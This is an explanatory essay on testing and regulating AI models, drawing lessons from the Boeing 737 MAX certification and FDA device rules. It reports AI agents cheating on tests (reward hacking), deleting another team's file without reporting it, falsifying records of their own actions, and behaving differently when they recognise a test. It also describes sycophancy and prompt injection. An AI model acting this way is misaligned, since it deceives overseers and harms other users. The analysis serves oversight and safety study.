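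The A/B test used realistic inputs because it drew on real conversations, but OpenAI judged those conversations by whether users liked them and returned, and a flattered user often does both. An automated test would have needed well-chosen conversations, probably long ones. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026), a language model played a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with other models for up to 25 turns. Every model gave way more often as the conversation went on. The simulated user adapted its arguments to the replies and exposed more failures than a script written in advance. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with giving in. A standard that prescribed a few fixed questions would therefore pass models that fail in a long, upsetting conversation.

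Huang also read the models' written reasoning where it was available. The reasoning often kept the correct position while the answer conceded the point. This makes the fault harder to treat as a gap in knowledge that a developer could fill with better data. It looks more like a learned response to people who disagree with the model.

OpenAI had no pass mark for behaviour either. The testers' doubts carried no fixed weight, so managers had to decide how much they mattered after seeing the encouraging figures. Setting a pass mark beforehand makes it harder to adjust the standard once the results are in. A pass mark for sycophancy is difficult to choose, though, because a model that never changed its answers when challenged would pass easily and be useless whenever the user was right. A fair test would have to count both giving in to users who are wrong and rejecting corrections from users who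 are right.

Finally, OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and judged the results. An outside examiner would have had no stake in whether users returned, but would still have passed the update if it had used OpenAI's list of tests. The main gap was the missing sycophancy test. Expert testers partly made up for it by raising doubts about the update. The lack of a pass mark and an independent judge helps explain why those doubts did not stop the launch.

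### The arithmetic of rare failures

The April fault was so common that it became obvious within a weekend, and a suitable test would probably have caught it. A fault that appears once in many thousands of uses is much harder to find, however good the test is.

Suppose that a model fails in a proportion *p* of its uses, and that a tester runs *n* independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tester does see none, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

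(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, that allows up to 300,000 failures a day. A billion is realistic for a popular chatbot, since 500 million weekly users would reach it by sending an average of two messages a day each.

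The bound is an upper limit, not a forecast, and the true number of failures could be zero. But testers cannot tell a perfect model from a fairly bad one with these tests. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a mistake, and would then fail 100,000 times a day. To lower the upper bound to one failure in a billion uses, about the rarity that aviation authorities require for catastrophic failures, a tester would need three billion clean results. Computers can generate the questions, but a person or program must also judge every answer correctly. Strictly speaking, the count starts again with each update, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

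How much this matters depends on the failure. It is a nuisance if a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word 300,000 times a day, but a public-health emergency if it encourages 300,000 people to stop taking their medicine. A single pass mark for all errors would be either far too strict about miscounted letters or far too lenient about dangerous medical advice.

This arithmetic also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what people will ask. That assumption is weak for a general-purpose model, because its users keep finding new uses for it. After the rollback, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its work.

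Suppose that 1% of those billion daily uses are conversations with someone in distress. If the 10,000 tests include no such conversations, a clean result gives no evidence about ten million conversations a day. If the tests match real use perfectly, they include 100 such conversations, and by the rule of three the failure rate among them could still be as high as 3%. That is again 300,000 failures a day, but all of them may affect the people least able to cope. An average over all users, such as the share who press the thumbs-up button, could easily hide this.

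The tests must also be independent of one another. Ten thousand rewordings of one question give a tester much less information than ten thousand different questions. Malicious users deliberately break the assumption by searching for inputs on which a model fails and repeating them. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic acknowledged in describing its own audits.

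A tester who knows which conversations are risky can do much better. If all 10,000 tests are realistic conversations with people in distress, finding no failures lowers the upper bound on the failure rate for that group from 3% to 3 in 10,000, or from 300,000 possible failures a day to 3,000. Knowing what to look for helps more here than running more tests, and much of that knowledge comes from past failures. A gradual release also helps, because real use supplies the sample that the tester could not invent, but it makes the first users test subjects, often without their knowledge.

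### What current tests measure

Two projects from late 2026 show more concretely what tests can establish. The first, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), examines how consistently models perform easy tasks. It contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers put each question to 18 models several times.

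On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When a family counted only if the model was right on every repeated try and variant, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Part of such a gap is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. But a buyer who will use the model for the same job every day needs to know how often it will be right repeatedly.

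The five best models got something right in every family when they had several tries, so they had the ability but their faults were intermittent. This makes the failures harder to treat as accidents. An accident investigator reproduces a failure, finds its cause and confirms the repair, but a model may answer correctly when asked the same question again.

The figures do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately selected for failures. They kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, and they also wanted failures that would look absurd. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Such a sample may well be useful to a safety tester, but nobody can use its failure rate to estimate how many failures would occur in a billion ordinary uses.

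The second project, Gray Swan's tracker, is more encouraging for anyone who wants common standards. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, the kind of cheating that OpenAI had found in its own models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion, much like the agent that emptied the mail-order firm's database.

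In the same scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a difference far too large to be chance. If a regulator set the limit at 10%, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass, as would Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%). Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) would fail, although Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, scored 4.1%. A good result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a developer cannot assume it holds for the next version or for its other models.

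A model's ranking on one property also doesn't carry over to another. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A firm choosing an agent to read customers' emails might reasonably prefer a model that ranked worse on cheating.

The tracker is much better for comparing models than for certifying that one is safe. The 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate ran from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders means little. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate held in real work, it would cheat in 8,000 of every million jobs. The test can identify a model that cheats half the time, but 25 scenarios are far too few to rule out a rare and disastrous kind of cheating.

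Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This protects the result but would be awkward for a test required by law, because a company that fails such a test usually expects to see what it failed. Gray Swan also says that it pays for its public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, and sells private tests to AI developers. This makes it more independent than OpenAI's testers were in April 2025, though less independent than a public laboratory could be.

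Cheating can also distort tests of what models can do. Britain's AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of this kind. A model may seem to have solved a difficult problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. The American standards agency NIST (2025) pointed out that such loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions. A standard based only on final scores would reward cheating, so an examiner has to check how models reached their answers.

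### Withdrawing a model after release

If tests before release will always miss some faults, a developer's ability to fix them afterwards matters a great deal. OpenAI could act quickly in April 2025 because ChatGPT runs on servers it controls. Without any action from users, it could issue new instructions to the model overnight and then replace the model itself in about 24 hours, a period it chose partly to avoid causing new problems.

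The same control had let OpenAI deliver the fault to all its users in two days, without an announcement or a chance to refuse. A rollback also helps only if the earlier version is better, and The Decoder reported that the March version OpenAI restored had sycophantic tendencies too. OpenAI's actions on Monday also came too late for anyone who had already acted on the chatbot's advice.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can only delete the download page, release a corrected version and warn people about the old one. Copies on other people's computers will keep working, and some users will have modified theirs and passed them on. A government could ban these copies but would have no practical way of finding them all. This already matters because the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Even if their developers fix this in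 the next version, anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

Published weights do have an advantage for testing. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, so a hospital that has tested its copy carefully can keep relying on the results. The provider of a hosted model can update it after a customer has tested it, so last month's results may no longer apply.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so they have to rely on testing beforehand, which is poorly suited to finding rare failures. They could reduce the risk by offering a new model only on their own servers at first and publishing the weights after some months of real use. That delay would have been more than long enough to expose the fault in GPT-4o. It would help less with failures that appear once in a million conversations, or only after somebody has downloaded the weights and trained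 the safeguards out of them.

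## Aviation: certification, investigation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators tolerate a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't prove through test flights that a system meets this standard, because that would require three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. Regulators rely on engineering analysis before an aircraft enters service and on investigation after something goes wrong. Both practices came under scrutiny when two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

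### How an aircraft gets its certificate

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A manufacturer presents its design, and the FAA decides which regulations apply. The two then agree on the analyses, laboratory tests and flight tests that will show whether the design complies. FAA staff, or employees of the manufacturer authorised to act for the agency, check the results. If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate for that exact design. The agency approves the factory separately, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate confirming that it matches the approved design.

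Much of the analysis concerns failure conditions, meaning the ways in which a system could fail and what would happen to the aircraft. Engineers rank each one by severity, and the ranking determines how rare the failure has to be:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Reduced control, or noticeably more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
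| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly a few deaths | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

Designers reach the lowest failure rates mainly by duplicating equipment. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two of them will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, provided the failures are independent. They would not be independent if ice blocked both sensors at once. The regulations therefore also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

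Software needs different treatment from hardware because it does not wear out. A programming mistake produces the same wrong result whenever the conditions for it arise, so it has no failure rate that engineers could use in a probability calculation. Manufacturers instead use development assurance, in which they trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. This work must be stricter for software whose failure could have more severe effects.

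A manufacturer also needs approval to change a certified design. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, it must show that the changed parts and anything they affect meet current regulations, with some exceptions, while unaffected parts can meet older ones. Once the aircraft is in service, manufacturers and airlines must report certain defects. The FAA can respond with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to repair the aircraft or fly it differently, or ground every aircraft of that type. Unlike the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, every airliner has a registration and a known operator, so a grounding order reaches all of them.

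### Learning from crashes and near misses

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the FAA, investigates American airline crashes. It has about 400 staff and has made more than 15,000 safety recommendations since 1967. The NTSB told senators in 2019 that it is not a regulator and does not set operating standards or certify equipment. This independence is useful because the FAA's decisions may have contributed to a crash. The government does not have to adopt the board's recommendations, but the transportation secretary must answer them in writing.

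Federal law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in lawsuits for damages. In practice, the ban covers the board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, while both sides can use the facts its investigators collected. This gives companies less reason to treat an investigation as the first stage of a trial, and injured people can still sue.

Crashes are too rare to reveal every hazard, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA's.

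The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. Someone who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days generally escapes a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, describes one report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, and Accascina flew through a corner of restricted airspace, thinking the controller had given permission. Nobody was in danger that time, but the same misunderstanding could have been fatal elsewhere. NASA publishes such lessons in a bulletin and an open database. It has received more than two million reports and now gets about 100,000 a year.

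Flying has become very safe. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in an accident in more than a decade.

It is harder to say how much of this the two learning systems achieved. Engines, navigation and collision warnings improved over the same decades, and every comparable country also investigated accidents, so there is no control. ASRS reports cannot show how common a hazard is because filing is voluntary, and a rise in reports may mean more danger or more trust in the system. The best evidence comes from individual cases in which a lesson can be traced from a report or a wreck to a change in the rules.

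### How the 737 MAX passed

Boeing developed the 737 MAX after Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320. Modifying the existing 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and airlines could expect their 737 pilots to need little retraining. But the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

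The first version of MCAS was for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend it to low speeds, where a control surface has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the maximum movement in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. JATR said MCAS had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

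Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how Boeing reached this classification. Boeing's test pilots sat in a simulator while the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it, and Boeing assumed that airline pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it promptly. FAA guidance allowed that assumption. But the test did not reproduce the sensor failure that might cause the movement. A false reading would also shake the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so a real crew would have to find the stabiliser problem among several others. After Boeing strengthened MCAS in 2016, pilots tried the new version in the simulator and Boeing kept the classification.

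The label greatly affected how many unintended activations were acceptable. Suppose 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year. At the rate acceptable for a major failure, the fleet could have 150 unintended activations a year, and the design would be safe only if crews coped with every one. At the rate for a catastrophic failure, it could have about one every 67 years, and the rule against single failures would have forbidden Boeing to rely on one sensor. Because the analysis began with a mistaken belief about pilots, the aircraft could be unsafe even if every later calculation was correct.

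The FAA was poorly placed to notice. It initially kept 58 of the project's 93 certification plans and delegated the other 35 to Boeing, but it handed over more work during the five-year programme, eventually including the flight controls. JATR criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently, though it did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing had mentioned the software at meetings in 2012 and 2013 without emphasising it. Courthouse News reported that the FAA's flight-test staff later learned of the changes but its certification engineers did not. MCAS also disappeared from the draft operating manual, which left the officials who set training requirements with incomplete information.

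The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA answered to both the company and the regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites internal surveys in which 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and later reviews agreed that Boeing and the agency had largely followed the certification process. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that they had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

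Critics have also blamed the decision to amend the 737's 1967 certificate instead of requiring a new one. A new certificate would have meant re-examining the old parts, but MCAS was new, so the FAA had to examine it either way. JATR's criticism is more convincing. It found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Reviewers assessed the changes separately, and nobody adequately assessed their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew.

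### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia flew a 737 MAX just after a mechanic had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor. The new sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the stabiliser had moved or that the crew had used switches to stop it.

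The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft without that information. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots fully countered all but the last few activations. All 189 people on board died. The previous flight had been a near miss with a known remedy, but the useful part of the report never reached the people who needed it.

Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to their flight manuals. The order did not name MCAS. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

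On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began to give false readings just after take-off. The flight data suggest that the crew did use the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. The data also suggest that they restored the power about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the type three days later, after China and the European Union had done so. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

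By September 2019, the NTSB had traced the crashes to the assumptions about pilots and pointed out that manufacturers were still using the same method for other aircraft. When it announced seven recommendations to the FAA, it said that it had not analysed the actions of the accident pilots, which was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. An inquiry looking for someone to blame might easily have stopped at the pilots and missed a fault that could have affected any manufacturer.

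Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop it from activating repeatedly. The main legal reform, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. It limited the delegation of safety-critical work and strengthened whistleblower protections. The FAA also had outside experts review the new software. Its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the experts made Boeing explain how its separate hazard assessments worked together for the whole aircraft.

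The lessons were only partly learned. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was recertifying the aircraft. The first certification had failed on this same issue. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists its recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule as open. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing.

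The first failure involved some dishonesty as well as honest mistakes. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. The crashes were still accidents in the sense that nobody intended them, but a safety analysis that depends on what a manufacturer tells its regulator has no good defence against deception.

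### Normal accidents and normalized deviance

Sociologists have proposed two deeper explanations of such disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while contradictory instrument readings misled the operators. Perrow doubted that more safety devices would prevent such accidents, because each device adds new interactions. Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and tightly coupled, yet seldom fail.

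The 737 MAX fits Perrow's theory only partly. A single bad sensor produced a confusing mix of warnings, and MCAS left the crews little time. But the disaster was hardly inevitable, since software that compared the two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes. OpenAI's failure in July 2026 also fits only partly. Nobody foresaw that the agents would find one another, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. But the coupling was loose, since two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face, and staff could have stopped the test at any time.

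Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines how people come to accept warnings. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the rubber seals of its booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more tolerable, until NASA treated a departure from the design as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen without bad faith, since the managers who approved the last launch thought it was safe.

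*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies and looks for four mechanisms. The first is production pressure, which makes people who urge caution prove that a launch is dangerous, when its advocates should have to prove that it is safe. Here the paper points to commercial and international competition. The second is past success, which creates false assurance when models pass benchmarks and cause no disaster. Third, divisions within an organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and the paper cites safety researchers who resign in protest. Fourth, outside overseers gradually lose their independence, and the paper cites companies that write and enforce their own safety policies.

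The events at OpenAI support some of this. What one team learned about the message board in May was a warning, but it never reached the people who rebuilt the service in July. There is less evidence of normalization. Engineers watched the shuttle's seals erode over years of flights, whereas OpenAI's warnings came within about six weeks, and some staff may never have recognised the danger, let alone got used to it.

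Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the analogy. They chose three famous disasters, so their cases cannot show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid one. Their evidence about AI companies is also consistent with organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. An engineer can measure an eroded seal, but it may be unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly. AI developers also discuss these risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did, though awareness alone may not protect them. Barkett and colleagues propose a useful test, comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies. The companies are probably learning if the rules change when new safety evidence appears, but normalization is the better explanation if the rules loosen when a competitor releases a model. Nobody has yet made this comparison systematically.

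### Certifying a model like an aircraft

A type certificate is meaningful because the design stays the same until the manufacturer asks to change it. AI developers change their models, instructions and surrounding software far more often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each finding should state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those change. A developer could also keep one version unchanged for customers who need that. But the history of MCAS is discouraging, because a single important change in a five-year programme left the safety documents out of date.

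Aviation regulators are dealing with machine learning largely by keeping it fixed and narrow. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap separates models that finish learning before they enter service from models that go on learning in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance that year covering only the first kind, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation. A typical proposed use is a camera system that recognises a runway. For ordinary code, development assurance requires developers to trace requirements to the code that implements them, but nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in such a model. EASA instead expects the developer to define the conditions in which the model will work, such as the weather, light and angle of approach, and to show that the training data cover them.

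This is promising for a runway detector but much less so for a chatbot. An aircraft has limits on speed, height and weight, and pilots train to stay within them. Nobody can list the conditions in which people will use a general-purpose model, but its developer can limit what it is able to do. The seller of the database agent could have stopped it from deleting more than 100 records without approval, whatever the customer asked or the agent was trying to achieve. An examiner could test that limit without predicting every task. Such a limit would do little to prevent bad advice, which needs no special permissions.

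The severity table would transfer to AI more easily than the billion-hour target. Developers could rank failures by their consequences and test the worst most strictly. But they could not establish very low failure rates by multiplying the failure rates of separate models, because two copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake, and different models trained on similar data may share many of their errors. The 737 MAX also suggests that where a safety case relies on a person to notice and correct the model's mistakes, the developer should test ordinary users under realistic distractions, with the failure that would actually occur.

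### Investigating a model's failures

Accident investigation looks easier to copy than certification. Barkett and colleagues recommend an AI counterpart to the NTSB, independent of regulators and industry, that would publish its findings in full. It would need legal powers to investigate without a developer's consent, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in depended on. It would also need somebody to act on its advice. The NTSB could send its recommendations on the 737 MAX to an agency that certifies every American airliner. No American agency certifies AI models, so an AI board would often have to persuade the companies, at least at first.

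Its investigators would need something like a flight recorder. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that developers log an agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning, and keep documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack this material, because developers contribute voluntarily and much of it is sensitive. With good records, AI investigators would have one advantage over aviation investigators, because they could rerun the same model in the same situation many times. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions, so the logs would have to be stored where the agent cannot edit them, just as pilots cannot edit a flight recorder. The written reasoning also needs careful handling, because penalising a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide the thought,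 as Ezell and colleagues note.

Airlines share their failures partly because a crash at one frightens passengers away from all of them. AI developers have a weaker common interest, because a customer who distrusts one chatbot can switch to a rival, and the victim of a failure may be a bystander such as Hugging Face. Publishing the details may also reveal research secrets or help an attacker. One company's report can still help another, as when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

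The Linux Foundation has nevertheless proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, for reports of AI security incidents. Accascina welcomes the idea in CircleID but objects that the participating organisations would run it, with governments only as observers and no neutral public body in the role NASA has in aviation. Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default. A reader replied that pilots file reports because they get limited immunity, which legislators are unlikely to offer AI companies after the summer's break-ins. The reader added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray even if nobody reports it, while outsiders cannot see into a company's test environment. Accascina conceded the point but said a common record would still be better than none.

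The Aviation Safety Reporting System supplements radar, inspections and mandatory reports, and would be a poor substitute for them. But it protects individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, not airlines. An AI scheme could likewise protect an engineer who reports strange behavior in a test, without excusing the employer.

All of this depends on regulators who understand what they regulate, and even the FAA had too few of them. JATR found very few human factors specialists on its certification staff, and some engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing had limited experience of key technical aspects of the 737 MAX. The gap is likely to be wider in AI, where, as Barkett and colleagues point out, people acquire the relevant expertise mostly by building the systems. Brundage and colleagues, who note that governments struggle to match private salaries, favour private auditors under public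 supervision. Such auditors could probably recruit better staff, but if developers chose and paid them, they would face much the same pressure as the Boeing employees who signed on the FAA's behalf.

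## Medical devices: approval for a stated use and reports of harm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which range from tongue depressors to pacemakers and programs that read X-rays. A piece of medical software could serve several purposes, and the one its maker declares largely determines whether the FDA examines it before sale. By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. None of them used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, although many people already ask chatbots about their health.

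### How a device reaches the market

A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. American law calls this purpose the product's "intended use", and the FDA does not have to accept the maker's account of it. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale can be evidence of what the maker intends.

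The FDA sorts devices by risk. Class I devices, such as bandages, must meet general requirements but rarely need a review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most AI devices. Class III covers high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, and generally requires premarket approval, for which the maker must produce clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

Most Class II devices reach the market by a quicker route called 510(k), after a section of the governing Act. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the maker can use the De Novo route and show that the device is safe and effective. The new device can then serve as a predicate for others.

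Clearance by similarity saves effort when a company makes a slightly different thermometer, but it is less reassuring when the earlier device had little testing, because each new device can be cleared with the same gap in evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes this criticism of AI devices, 78% of which are for radiology. A program may find tumours accurately in stored scans without anyone having checked whether patients live longer when doctors use it.

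### An eye-screening program from trial to update

IDx-DR, which checks for eye damage caused by diabetes, had much stronger evidence than most AI devices. Staff at a primary-care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program recommends either a visit to a specialist or another test in 12 months. It was intended only for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with this eye disease. It worked with one model of camera and indicated only whether the disease was more than mild.

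This made a decisive trial possible. The company enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites and compared the program's answers with those of expert graders. Abràmoff and colleagues, who published the trial in 2018, had set the pass marks in advance. The program had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%.

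Even a program that passes makes many mistakes. If 240 of 1,000 patients have the disease, IDx-DR would miss about 31 of them and refer about 71 of the others unnecessarily. The FDA could weigh those errors against a clear benefit, since about half of Americans with diabetes were not seeing an eye doctor every year. In April 2018 the agency authorised the program through the De Novo route, making it the first AI device that could give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image.

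The decision created a new category of device, and makers of similar programs could use IDx-DR as their predicate. They also had to document how large a technical change could affect safety or effectiveness. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, obtained 510(k) clearance for newer versions in 2021 and 2022. That pace is manageable for an eye-screening program, but developers update chatbots far more often.

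### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA normally evaluates a device as it exists on one date and requires a new submission for any significant change. To make updates easier, it proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

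In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If a later change is on the list and passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it without another submission.

A plan for an eye-screening program might let the maker retrain it for a second camera if the new version still detects at least 85% of cases in a fresh set of photographs. The plan would not let the maker add a test for glaucoma, because that would change the program's intended purpose.

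Nobody could write an equally complete plan for a general-purpose model. The maker of an eye-screening program knows what a change might damage, but one training run can alter a chatbot's behaviour in thousands of uses. For example, a plan written a month before OpenAI's April 2025 update would probably have required the same tests that the update passed.

A plan is more realistic for a particular product built on a general-purpose model, such as software that drafts radiology reports. The maker could test each new version of the model on the same kinds of scan before switching to it. But another company usually controls the model and may change it without warning. Under existing FDA guidance on bought-in software, the device maker "gives up software life cycle control" but remains responsible for the device's safety. The maker would therefore need a contract that keeps the old version available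 while it tests the new one.

A plan could also protect limits on what a product can do. For instance, the database agent's seller might be free to change the underlying model as long as a cap on unapproved deletions stayed in place.

### Who reports harm, and what goes missing

After a device goes on sale, several groups have different duties to report problems:

| Who reports | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Usual deadline |
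|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | To the FDA and manufacturer | To the FDA and manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | To the FDA and manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |
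| Doctor's office or patient | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |

A manufacturer must report within five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The duty to report malfunctions covers some near misses, which is more than many reporting laws require.

The FDA publishes the reports, without patients' names, in a database called MAUDE. An entry typically identifies the device and its maker, classes the event as a death, injury or malfunction, and briefly describes what happened. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so 50 reports could mean that a device is dangerous or just that many people use it.

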